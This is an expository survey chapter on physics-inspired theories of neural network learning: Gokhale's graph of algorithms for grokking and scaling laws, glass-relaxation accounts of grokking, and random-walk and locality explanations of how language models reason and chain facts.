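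## Training as movement on a graph of learned algorithms

The percolation models in the previous section link concepts or questions to one another. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), the physicist Shreyas Gokhale proposed a graph whose nodes are entire algorithms. In this model, a network carries out one algorithm at a time, and training moves it along links from one to the next. Gokhale used the model to explain scaling laws, grokking and the sudden appearance of abilities.

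### Nodes, links and heights

A network trained on addition modulo 67 could store the sums it has seen and guess the rest, or it could learn a rule that works for every sum. These two algorithms are different nodes in the graph. Gokhale conjectures that the weights of every network encode statements in some formal language, and that these statements combine into algorithms. The support for this comes from cases where researchers analysed how trained networks work and found a recognisable method.

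Each node has a height, which Gokhale calls its fallibility:

$$F(M) = \sum_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{true}}(y|x)\,\|\,P_M(y|x)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every possible input $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the algorithm's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For a question with one right answer, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the algorithm assigns to that answer. There are 4,489 addition problems modulo 67. An algorithm that has memorised half of them and gives all 67 answers equal probability on the rest has a divergence of $\ln 67$, or about 4.2, on each unseen problem, so its fallibility is about 9,400. The fallibility of the correct rule is zero.

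Both algorithms have near-zero training loss, so they have about the same height in the loss landscape. A node also covers many points of the landscape, because it includes every weight setting that carries out the same algorithm, including those that differ only by a swap of hidden units.

The average wait before a hop from node $i$ to node $j$ is

$$\tau_{ij} = \tau^0_{ij}\, e^{\beta(F_j - F_i)}$$

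where $\tau^0_{ij}$ depends on the data and the network, and $\beta$ sets how much height matters. Physicists use the same formula for heat-driven hops over energy barriers. Its use here is hard to justify, because SGD computes its steps from training examples only. A network's errors on sums it has never seen cannot affect its movements, yet the whole difference of 9,400 in the example comes from such sums.

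Gokhale chose these rates because they are simple and agree with measured performance, and acknowledges that deriving them from the weights is currently too difficult. The graph is therefore inferred. Researchers have identified a few algorithms that could be its nodes, but the paper does not measure any links.

### Grokking as a missing route

A memorising solution is easy to find because it requires only storage. In arithmetic, only a few of the very many possible algorithms are correct, so a network that has memorised its examples may take a long time to find one. Gokhale assumes that training examples allow the network to hop between nodes, so the average number of links per node is proportional to the dataset size $D$. Shrinking the dataset removes links. Below a critical size $D_c$, no route joins the memorising node to the generalising node, and the network never generalises, however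 long it trains.

Above $D_c$, Gokhale takes the rate of grokking to be proportional to the surplus of links over the threshold, which gives a grokking time of

$$t_g \propto \frac{1}{D - D_c}$$

If $D_c$ is 30 per cent of all possible examples, raising the training set from 40 to 50 per cent doubles the surplus from 10 points to 20 and halves the grokking time. At 31 per cent, grokking takes ten times as long as at 40 per cent. Going from 80 to 90 per cent shortens the time by only a sixth.

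Model size determines which nodes the graph contains. A small network cannot carry out some algorithms, and if every path to a good algorithm passes through one of those, no amount of data helps. A slightly larger network may be able to carry out the missing algorithm and so gain a new ability. This fits a result in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), where larger networks needed less data to generalise on modular addition.

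The step from a threshold to a law for the grokking time is weak. If the graph is random, its giant component is small just above the threshold, and a network can grok only if the start and end nodes of its walk both lie in that component. With 1.1 times the threshold number of links, the component holds 18 per cent of nodes, so the chance that it contains both is only about 3 per cent. That chance rises to 34 per cent at 1.5 times the threshold and 63 per cent at twice the threshold. Slightly above $D_c$, most networks should therefore never grok, and the share that do should rise gradually as links are added. Gokhale's law does not account for this. The paper also assumes the rate of grokking instead of calculating how long a walk between the two nodes takes.

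### From random walks to scaling laws

To model scaling laws, Gokhale adapts the trap model, which Jean-Philippe Bouchaud introduced in 1992 to describe glasses. In this adaptation, the network wanders among algorithms of about equal fallibility and occasionally crosses a large barrier to reach less fallible ones.

The barriers vary in height, and Gokhale assumes that the chance of one being higher than $h$ is $e^{-\beta\mu h}$, where $\mu$ is a constant. Crossing it takes about $\tau_0 e^{\beta h}$, so the wait is longer than $t$ only if $h$ exceeds $\ln(t/\tau_0)/\beta$. The chance of that is

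$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \left(\frac{t}{\tau_0}\right)^{-\mu}$$

When $\mu$ is below 1, the longest wait makes up much of the total. Among $N_b$ barriers, a wait as long as the longest has a probability of about $1/N_b$, so crossing them all takes a time of order $\tau_0 N_b^{1/\mu}$. Gokhale also assumes that fallibility is proportional to $1/N_b$, so after $S$ training steps fallibility is proportional to $(\tau_0/S)^{\mu}$.

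The walk on the graph determines $\tau_0$, the time the network spends on one level before it reaches a place from which it can hop. In a time $t$ the walk covers a distance proportional to $(\gamma t)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 1/2 for an ordinary random walk and 1 for steady progress in one direction. The speed $\gamma$ is proportional to $D$, because more data means more links. The distance to the nearest exit shrinks with the number of weights $N$ as $N^{-1/d_f}$, where $d_f$ is the fractal dimension of the level. Putting these together gives

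$$F \propto S^{-\mu}\, D^{-\mu}\, N^{-\mu/(\alpha d_f)}$$

The type of walk therefore affects only the exponent for model size. With $\mu = 0.1$ and an ordinary random walk, that exponent is 0.1 if $d_f = 2$ and 0.05 if $d_f = 4$. The data exponent comes from the barriers, and Gokhale obtained $\mu \approx 0.1$ by matching the data exponent to a 2020 measurement on language models.

The derivation assumes a power law, $F \propto 1/N_b$. If each barrier halved the fallibility instead, the loss would fall as $2^{-(S/\tau_0)^{\mu}}$, which is not a power law. The exponents $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $d_f$ are all free, so they can also fit a wide range of measurements. The one firm prediction is that the exponents for data and training time are equal, which Michaud's quantisation model also predicts. Testing it requires varying data and training time separately. When a language model sees each text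 once, steps and data increase together, so its loss should fall as $D^{-2\mu}$.

Gokhale also noticed that 0.1 is close to 0.144, the exponent with which the energy of a simulated glass falls over time. The later estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 for dataset size are much further from 0.144.

The paper uses spin glasses only as an analogy. Gokhale compares the landscape of a language model with the rugged energy landscapes of structural and spin glasses, and takes the exponential distribution of barriers from work on disordered systems. The paper contains no couplings, replicas or overlaps. It also differs from Bouchaud's model, in which each hop leads to a trap of random depth, independent of the system's past, whereas Gokhale's network improves with every hop.

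### Comparing the law with measured times

Gokhale says the grokking law agrees with the theory and experiments of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022). *Towards Understanding Grokking* studied ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 in a network that gives each number a position and adds the positions. If the training set contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which both equal 2, the positions of 0 and 2 must add up to twice the position of 1, so 1 is halfway between them. Adding 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 to the training set puts 2 halfway between 1 and 3. The four numbers are then evenly spaced, and a network that has also seen 1 + 2 can answer 0 + 3 correctly without having seen it.

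With too few sums, the spacing remains undetermined. The theory predicts that around 40 per cent of the data provides enough sums, and that the time to reach even spacing falls as more are added. Experiments agreed with the threshold, but Liu and colleagues describe the agreement on times as qualitative, and they did not fit $1/(D-D_c)$. Their theory also doesn't need a graph of algorithms. The data must instead link the positions of the numbers, which researchers can inspect in a trained network.

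The original measurements fit the law $1/(D-D_c)$ poorly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to combine permutations of five objects. When the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the data, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. An increase of 45 per cent per point multiplies the time by 6.4 between 30 and 25 per cent. The law gives the same factor if $D_c$ is about 24.1 per cent, but the increase per point then grows from 20 to 108 per cent. Power and colleagues call the growth exponential. An exponential never becomes infinite, so it implies no true critical size, only a size below which training takes longer than researchers are willing to wait.

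Longer training would distinguish these two possibilities. With exponential growth, ten times more steps would let networks generalise with about six percentage points less data. With Gokhale's law, the reduction would be less than one point, because 25 per cent is already close to $D_c$.

A larger survey suggests a third form. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. Among the 297 runs that grokked, the time fell as $D^{-2.04}$, so doubling the data made grokking about four times faster. Kataria did not try a critical size. Choosing $D_c$ as 23 per cent makes Gokhale's law agree with the fitted power at both ends of the range:

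| Share of data used in training | Relative time, $D^{-2.04}$ | Relative time, $1/(D-D_c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 97% | 1 | 1 |

Kataria used only these four shares, and the fitted formula leaves 27 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the published fit cannot rule out either curve. The fit also excludes 59 runs that had not grokked after 150,000 steps, so the longest grokking times are missing.

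The law breaks down at large dataset sizes. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500 once the data exceeded the critical size. The network needed about 500 steps to fit its training examples. The law has no such minimum, so at best it describes the delay between memorisation and generalisation.

More data can also slow learning down. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to write out the table of scores that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. The networks reached high accuracy fastest at an intermediate dataset size and needed more steps with larger datasets. This slowdown did not appear in three-digit multiplication.

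In simpler tasks, So and colleagues found a probable reason why more data can slow training. One such task is a row of cells where each cell's next value is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Neither neighbour alone predicts the result on average, but in a small sample one of them will correlate with it slightly by chance, which helps the network start learning. This correlation weakens as the dataset grows. In Gokhale's picture, by contrast, extra data only adds links, so it should never slow training.

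### The threshold over many runs

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often networks generalise rather than how long they take to do so. Ootani repeatedly trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on sums and products of digits modulo a number up to 10, using different random seeds. A run counted as successful if the network answered at least 70 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

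The threshold was sharp. On $ab + cd$ modulo 7, none of three runs succeeded with 5 per cent of the possible questions in the training set, and all three succeeded with 10 per cent. Modulo 10, four of ten runs succeeded with 20 per cent and all ten with 30 per cent. The threshold rose with the number of possible answers and depended much less on the formula. Gokhale's theory allows for a threshold, but it could not have predicted this pattern because it gives no way to calculate $D_c$.

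These success rates allow a rough test of the random-graph version of the theory. Across two tasks modulo 10, 7 of 20 runs succeeded at 20 per cent coverage. A random graph that connects 35 per cent of its node pairs would connect about 73 per cent if it had 50 per cent more links, so about 15 of 20 runs should succeed at 30 per cent coverage. Ootani saw 19 succeed. The observed transition looks sharper than percolation on a random graph, although Gokhale did not commit to that type of graph.

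Other results show that a route can exist even when a training run fails. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same data, starting weights and order of examples, and differed only in the number of processor threads, which alters rounding errors. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed, though the total number of successes was similar for the two thread settings, at 74 and 81. Both networks in a pair have the same data and hence the same graph, so in those 49 pairs a route existed and one network did not reach its end in time. Success also depended on weight decay. On addition modulo 10, with 80 per cent of the data, the success rate was 20 per cent without weight decay, 90 per cent at a strength of 0.1 and zero at 1.0.

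Ootani's study does not test the law for grokking times, because it did not measure how the time depends on the amount of data. The delay was also short. In the runs Ootani examined closely, training accuracy was never far ahead of accuracy on unseen examples, so these experiments are mostly evidence about the conditions under which a network can generalise at all.

A further difficulty is that percolation is a continuous transition, because the giant component grows from nothing, whereas the threshold that Bi and colleagues found at about 40 per cent of the sums may be abrupt. In their first set of experiments, a statistic that turns negative at abrupt transitions tended towards zero, as percolation would require. In a second set, with numbers up to 397, it was clearly negative. Yet at the two largest sizes the runs did not split into generalising and non-generalising groups, which an abrupt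 transition should produce.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) derives a critical dataset size from weight decay, without using a graph. Weight decay favours the solution that needs the smallest weights. Memorising more examples needs larger weights, while a general rule needs the same weights for any number of examples. If memorising needs one unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule needs 20 units, weight decay favours the rule above 2,000 examples.

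The two explanations differ on what happens if a network that has generalised continues training on less data than the critical size. In the circuit efficiency explanation, weight decay then favours memorisation, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. In Gokhale's graph, the missing links also block the path back to memorisation, so the network should stay at the generalising node. The paper on circuit efficiency predicted this loss of generalisation, which it calls ungrokking, and found it in experiments.

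### The same path before and after

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that transformers that reuse the same layer repeatedly do not compute their answers differently after grokking. This conflicts with Gokhale's description of grokking as a move from one algorithm to another, which implies that the computation changes. The task was to combine two facts, as in finding the birth year of someone's wife. Training included 40,000 invented facts, but 5 per cent of them never appeared in a combined question. To answer a combined question in two steps, the network must first identify the linking person, who is the wife in this example. He and colleagues checked whether that person could be identified from the middle layers.

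The network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps but did not reliably answer combined questions about the held-out facts until after a million steps. It learned the two-step method early on for the other facts, then gradually extended it to the held-out facts. When He and colleagues added training questions that used every fact in both positions, networks learned the same method within 300,000 steps, without grokking.

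This undermines the idea that the network moves from a memorising node to a generalising one in a single step. The process looks more like many small steps, each adding facts to a method the network already has. It is still consistent with the graph, because Gokhale defines any change in the predicted answers as a move to a new node.

He and colleagues also produced "fake grokking", in which accuracy rose late but the networks got the correct answers without going through the linking person. A late jump in test accuracy therefore does not show which algorithm a network has reached. Even the networks with the proper method could use a newly learned fact in the first step of a question but not in the second, so they had not fully mastered the rule. All these results come from networks that reuse their layers, and ordinary transformers are much worse at this task.

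### Grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass

A rival account, also from physics, describes a network that has memorised its data as a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) treats training loss as energy. In this account, training quickly lowers the loss and leaves the network in a memorising state far from equilibrium, and grokking is the slow relaxation that follows.

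Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy. An entropy difference of 10 means a volume about 22,000 times larger. A computer cannot measure these volumes directly, so they used a simulation that moves through weight space and is pushed away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited often. Eventually it visits all combinations equally, and the accumulated pushes give the entropy. The largest runs took 60 to 80 million updates, at about 100 hours of GPU time per million.

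The experiments applied the method to a one-layer transformer trained on half of all examples of three tasks modulo 67. For $x+y$ and $x^2+y$, both of which show grokking, most weight settings with low training loss generalise well. Ordinary training first reaches a region of low loss and poor test accuracy, which has much lower entropy, and then moves to high accuracy. Entropy did not dip during this second stage. A dip would have meant that the network had to pass through a rare intermediate state. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, which the network never learned, typical low-loss settings did not generalise.

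Two further experiments support this account. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 30, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to equilibrium throughout. They also built an optimiser, WanD, that steers away from loss values it has already visited. On addition, WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, like the usual method, but test accuracy rose with hardly any delay after training accuracy. The length of the model's weight vector grew to about 175.

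A popular explanation, from *Omnigrok* (2022), attributes grokking to weight decay slowly shrinking weights that start too large. Kataria confirmed that shrinking accompanies grokking. In all 14 runs with a noticeable delay, the weights were smaller at generalisation than at memorisation, typically by more than half. But WanD shows that a network can generalise without this shrinking.

Gokhale places barriers between the memorising and generalising nodes, citing as evidence the rise in test loss that Power and colleagues observed before the final fall. Overfitting is a more ordinary explanation for that rise, since a network that overfits becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The glass account of Zhang and colleagues contradicts Gokhale's. They found no barrier, and they attribute the delay in generalisation to tiny gradients at low training loss.

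The entropy measurements do not test percolation, however, because volume does not show whether regions connect. For example, one corridor could lead from low to medium accuracy and end there, while another leads from medium to high. The volume at every accuracy would be large, but no route would run from low to high. Zhang and colleagues also measured entropy only with half the data, which is above the usual threshold, so Gokhale would expect a route there too. Repeating the measurement with 20 per cent of the data would be more informative. If most low-loss settings then failed to generalise, the volumes alone would explain the critical dataset size, without a missing route.

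The evidence that a memorising network behaves like a glass is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a network is far from equilibrium, but left to future work whether it ages or has other measurable properties of a glass. Their measurements cover only one small type of transformer.

Barriers may still matter in other networks. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* studied linear networks that the researchers had trapped in a poor state by changing the strength of a penalty on large weights. The networks escaped only when SGD noise carried them over an energy barrier, and across two orders of magnitude the escape time depended on the noise as it does in heat-driven hopping. Kerr Winter and Janssen tested other networks by training them at several noise levels. The same test on the transformers of Zhang and colleagues would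 show whether barriers cause the delay in those transformers.

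## Reasoning as a random walk on a graph of facts

Gokhale's random walk moves among algorithms during training. Other researchers use random walks on a graph of facts to explain how a trained language model reaches conclusions that its training text never states. *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the training text resembles random walks on a graph of concepts, where each link is a statement or argument leading from one concept to the next. A model trained on such text would answer a question by adding up the walks that connect the concepts in the question, weighting some kinds of walk more than others.

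### A weighted sum over walks

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). These graphs have gaps, and a rule can often fill them. A rule $h$ is a sequence of relations, such as "child of" followed by "child of", which leads to a grandparent. Let $P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$ be the probability that a random walk from entity $e_1$ follows the relations in $h$ and arrives at $e_2$. The score of $e_2$ as an answer to a question about $e_1$ and the relation $r$ is

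$$S(e_2 \mid e_1, r) = \sum_h w_r(h)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$$

where the weight $w_r(h)$ measures how well rule $h$ predicts relation $r$. The probability of each answer is then proportional to $e^{S/T}$, with the temperature $T$ set to 0.01.

A graph of three people has four triples: (Ada, child of, Ben), (Ada, lives with, Carl), (Ben, child of, Carl) and (Carl, parent of, Ben). We want to find whose grandchild Ada is. A walker at Ada moves to Ben or Carl with equal probability, and each of them has only one outgoing edge.

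| Relations followed from Ada | End of the walk | Probability | Weight for "grandchild of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| child of | Ben | 1/2 | 0 |
| lives with | Carl | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| child of, child of | Carl | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| lives with, parent of | Ben | 1/2 | 0 |

Carl scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 and Ben scores 0. The two would tie if every rule had the same weight, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on the triples already in the graph.

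They then trained small transformers from scratch on random walks over a graph, using a separate made-up symbol for each entity and relation so that the network could not infer anything from names. The network had to complete triples missing from the graph. On the two smallest of their five graphs, Countries and the medical graph UMLS, the weighted sum's answer probabilities were always closer to the network's, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, than those of an unweighted sum. On Countries, which has only two relations, the network's accuracy converged to that of the weighted sum.

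On UMLS, which has 49 relations, the network was consistently more accurate than the formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rule's reliability depends on the starting entity as well as the relation, a dependence their weights cannot express. If they are right, the network was doing something the formula leaves out.

Even a perfect match would not identify the mechanism. In the example, a network that relied only on "lives with" would give the same answer as one that relied only on "child of, child of", although it would have learned a coincidence rather than a rule. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence between the answers is at most the divergence between the rule weights. This bound does not let us infer the weights from the answers, because very different weights can give similar answers. Wang and colleagues call their account one of many valid explanations.

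Accuracy also depended on the length of the training walks. It rose a lot when the maximum length went from one link to five, but on most of the five graphs it fell slightly beyond some best length. Longer walks contain more unrelated facts. On Countries, the correct answer is always three links away, yet networks trained on shorter walks still got some answers right, so a network can find an answer without having been trained on walks that cover the whole route.

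### Spliced solutions to mathematics problems

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wang and colleagues treated existing solutions as walks on a hidden graph and generated new walks from them. For each step in a solution, they averaged the network's internal activity over the question and all the steps so far. They sorted these averages into 100 clusters, which served as the graph's nodes. A new walk follows one solution for a few steps, then jumps to another solution's step in the same cluster and continues from there.

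They trained language models on such walks for 500 steps and then on the original solutions for 2,000. The baseline models trained on the original solutions for all 2,500 steps.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics), baseline | GSM8K, with walks | Average of five datasets, baseline | Average, with walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.8% | 26.1% | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| Yi 6B | 32.2% | 33.1% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
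| Llama 2 7B | 26.8% | 28.5% | 44.8% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 55.3% |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points in all 20 pairings of model and dataset. As with knowledge graphs, there was a best walk length, which was 10 steps for the two mathematics datasets whose solutions average about four or five steps, and 5 steps for the one whose solutions average 1.4 steps.

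The gains were sensitive to the settings. On the three mathematics datasets, Llama 2 7B averaged 36.7 per cent without walks and 39.6 per cent with the chosen settings of 500 steps of walks and 100 clusters. The average fell to 36.3 per cent with 1,000 steps, and to 36.7 per cent, the same as without walks, with 200 clusters. Varied practice might also help for reasons unrelated to graphs. Splicing reasoning steps at random, without clusters, would be the natural control.

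The spliced solutions also show how real reasoning differs from a random walk, which has no memory of how it reached its current node. One cluster contains both "Ben collected 36/3 = 12 shells" and "Emily sold 180/3 = 60 oranges". A walk that reaches Ben's shells can therefore continue with Emily's oranges and double them, whereas a real solution has to keep using Ben's 12. Wang and colleagues suspect that such jumps are why too much training on walks hurts. They reduce the problem by computing each node from the entire solution so far, so that a node includes information about earlier steps. But the more of the earlier steps a node includes, the weaker the assumption that the text follows a random walk becomes.

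In ordinary text, too, words far back still help to predict the next one, as in the measurements behind the scaling theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns concepts rather than words, but there is no agreed way to extract the graph of concepts from a corpus and check whether the text follows a random walk on it.

### Why intermediate steps help at all

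Writing out intermediate steps improves a model's answers even though it gives the model no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this to locality, the tendency of training text to mention closely related things together and distantly related things apart. An encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France seldom describes the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital does better if it first writes "Paris", because each of the two steps then resembles something in its training text.

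In symbols, suppose a learner has often seen $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

and the learner can estimate both factors on the right from its data.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables. Their learner sees only neighbouring pairs, and a penalty pulls its estimates towards equal probabilities for all values. It has no data on other pairs to counteract this penalty, so its direct estimates for them are uniform. Its estimates for neighbours lie between the true distribution and the uniform one.

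Let each variable be 0 or 1, and let each match its predecessor with probability 0.9. If $A$ is 1, the true probability that $C$ is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose the penalty moves each neighbour estimate halfway to 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7. The estimate through $B$ is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, only slightly closer to the truth than the direct estimate of 0.5. Each link halves the estimate's difference from 0.5, so after five links the difference would be only 1/32 of what it should be. The theorem guarantees that steps reduce the bias, but in a long chain with imperfect links the reduction may be tiny.

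Prystawski and colleagues used artificial worlds with 100 yes-or-no variables, connected at random and chosen to depend strongly on each other. They trained a transformer on a million text samples from each world, but chose 25 pairs of strongly related, non-neighbouring variables and never let the two variables in a pair appear in the same sample. They then asked the transformer for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other, either directly or after it had written values for other variables.

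| Training samples | Direct answers | Effect of intermediate variables |
|---|---|---|
| Small neighbourhoods of related variables | Poor for unseen pairs | Large improvement |
| Nearly all variables at once | Slow, steady improvement with training | Almost none |
| Small groups drawn from the wrong neighbourhoods | Close to each variable's overall frequency | No reliable steps to chain together |

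The network did about as well when it chose its own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit does not come just from producing more text. For pairs of variables that appeared together in local samples, direct answers were already almost perfect, so intermediate steps were unnecessary.

Local data also required less training. A network trained on neighbourhoods and answering in steps matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens (word fragments). A network trained on all the variables, including the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

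The locality argument needs weaker assumptions than path aggregation, since it requires only that related things appear together in the text. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues found a best length for their walks, because a very long walk makes any two entities about equally likely to appear in the same passage. The trained transformers departed from the theory in one detail. For unseen pairs, they fell back on each variable's overall frequency instead of equal probabilities, and Prystawski and colleagues do not explain why.

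### Finding a route across a synthetic graph

*Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studies reasoning as an explicit walk on a graph. Each graph has 200 nodes, with one-way links and no loops. A two-layer transformer must determine whether a path leads from a start node to a goal node. One version of the network answers at once, and another first writes out a path. The training data includes every link, so a failure means the network could not combine links it had seen.

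Writing out the path improved accuracy on pairs of nodes that had not appeared in training. The advantage was greater when the nodes were arranged in ten layers with links only from each layer to the next, which makes routes longer. To find the cause, Khona and colleagues limited how many layers the training paths could span and tested the networks on pairs at least that far apart. The advantage grew as the training paths got shorter.

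If training paths span at most three layers, for instance, no example joins layer 1 to layer 7. A network that writes out its route can follow part of one training path to layer 3, part of another to layer 5 and part of a third to layer 7. A network that answers at once has to join these parts internally, in only two layers of computation. Short training paths are a form of locality, so the result agrees with what Prystawski and colleagues found in a different task.

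The networks made two kinds of error. A misstep uses a link that does not exist, and a planning failure follows real links to the wrong place. The networks learned to avoid missteps first, and their planning began to improve at around the 200th training step. This order makes sense because avoiding a misstep depends only on whether a single link exists, while planning well depends on everything beyond the next node.

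Khona and colleagues next fixed a start and a goal and generated 3,000 paths at each of several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable next nodes more likely to be sampled. At low temperatures the network produced only a few distinct paths, nearly all valid. Raising the temperature produced more distinct paths but a smaller share of valid ones, because a single wrong step makes a whole path invalid. The number of distinct valid paths was greatest at intermediate temperatures.

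The networks also produced paths that were shorter on average than the true paths between the same nodes, even though each training path was chosen at random from all the possible ones. In a simplified network with a single attention layer, Khona and colleagues found that this happens because the network moves to a node that its internal representation places close to the goal. A simple procedure that copies this rule answered 99.8 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 99.6 per cent for the trained network, and more than three quarters of their paths were identical.

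This mechanism differs from a weighted sum over walks because the network compares distances one step at a time and never scores whole routes. The distances might summarise the many training paths, so the two descriptions may be compatible at some level. But the evidence for this mechanism comes from looking inside a network, while the work on knowledge graphs only compared answer probabilities.

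In another experiment, examples in the prompt showed which of several small graphs were connected. The network could follow chains of connections in orders that were not in its training data, but it failed whenever a chain was longer than any in that data. Khona and colleagues expect large language models to fail in the same way on reasoning longer than their training examples, but they did not test this.

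### How large a model a graph needs

A model that reasons without writing out steps must store everything it needs in its weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?*, relate the number of weights this takes to the entropy rate of a random walk, the average unpredictability of its next hop. They use the walk with the highest entropy rate that the graph allows, which is $\log_2 \lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere.

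In the four-node graph used earlier to introduce random walks, where A, B and C form a triangle and D is connected only to C, $\lambda$ is about 2.17, so the rate is 1.12 bits per hop, compared with 1.09 for the equal-chance walk. The new walk has the higher rate because it goes from C to D only 21 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. From D it can only return to C, so that hop adds no uncertainty.

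A knowledge graph also has different kinds of link. Wang and colleagues add a second term, $H^r$, the average uncertainty about which relation the walker will follow next, and multiply the sum by the number of entities $N_e$:

$$H(G) = N_e\left(\log_2 \lambda + H^r\right)$$

They call this the graph search entropy. Let the triangle's links mean "colleague of" and the link between C and D mean "neighbour of". The relation is uncertain only at C, by 0.75 bits, and the walker spends 37 per cent of its time there, so $H^r$ is 0.28 bits. The total is 4 × (1.12 + 0.28), or 5.6 bits. The second term partly repeats uncertainty counted in the first, because knowing that the walker went from C to D also tells you which relation it followed.

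Wang and colleagues grew test graphs that obey randomly generated rules of two to four relations. New entities linked preferentially to well-connected ones, as in many real networks. The team trained transformers with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion weights on single triples, then tested them with ten-option questions about unseen triples that follow from the training triples. For each graph, they recorded the model size with the lowest test loss.

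| Change to the graph | Best model size | Performance at the best size |
|---|---|---|
| More triples sampled from the same graph | Larger | Better |
| More kinds of relation | Larger | Better |
| More entities, with triples in proportion | Larger | Worse |
| More rules | About the same | Best at 20 rules |

Across these graphs, the best model size rose roughly linearly with graph search entropy, by about 124 weights per bit. The line accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. A graph with 10,000 entities and 8 bits per entity has 80,000 bits, which at this slope corresponds to about 10 million weights. The one real graph tested was FB15K-237, which has 14,505 entities and 310,116 triples from the public database Freebase. Its best model size was close to the line fitted to the synthetic graphs.

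The slope is about 0.008 bits per weight, whereas an earlier study of memorised facts found a capacity of 2 bits per weight. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to reasoning being harder than recall and partly to the difference between the two measures. That difference could be large. For example, if 10,000 entities form a ring in random order, joined by a single relation, a walker always has two options, so the graph search entropy is 10,000 bits. Recording the order of the ring takes about 118,000 bits. Graph search entropy depends only on how many options a walker has, but a network must also store which options they are.

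The networks in these experiments trained on separate triples and never saw a walk, yet they learned to infer missing facts. Path aggregation, or summing walks seen in training, therefore cannot be the only way a transformer learns to combine facts. Walks in the training data may still make learning to do so easier, as they did in the 2024 experiments.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 version claimed that a model can be too large. As size increased, the training loss kept falling, but the test loss fell and then rose, which Wang and colleagues attributed to excessive memorisation. Accuracy changed only slightly. Loss can rise without any change in accuracy when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. For example, if the probability a network gives to the right answer on a question it gets wrong drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss on that question rises from 2.3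 to 6.9. The networks also trained without weight decay and went through the triples of FB15K-237 about 30 times, conditions that favour overfitting.

The final version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2026), draws the weaker conclusion that smaller networks can reach the same lowest loss as larger ones with enough training. The "optimal" size is now the smallest that reaches this loss. The slope of 124 weights per bit is unchanged. The proofs use a measure of loss that cannot rise as training continues, so overfitting late in training no longer counts against a large network. Some passages still describe a U-shaped curve, but the paper no longer concludes that extra weights do harm.

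The final version also contains a theorem that the smallest sufficient size is proportional to graph search entropy. One of its strong assumptions is that entities have random names, so nothing learned about one helps with another. The paper argues that real language, where names carry meaning, should need fewer weights than the theorem predicts. Another assumption is that each entity's possible answers have a short code whose length grows in proportion to their uncertainty. Most of the upper bound follows from this assumption alone.

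The formula also leaves out the number of steps in a question. The average rule length appears in the proof only as a constant, and the rules in the experiments were never longer than four relations. Other evidence suggests that length matters a great deal. Yao, Du and colleagues (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*) trained transformers to answer questions of two, three and four steps without writing out the intermediate steps. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers grew linearly. One possible reason is that the number of routes also grows exponentially. With ten links per entity, a given start has 100 two-step routes and 10,000 four-step ones, while a model that writes out its steps chooses among only ten links at a time.

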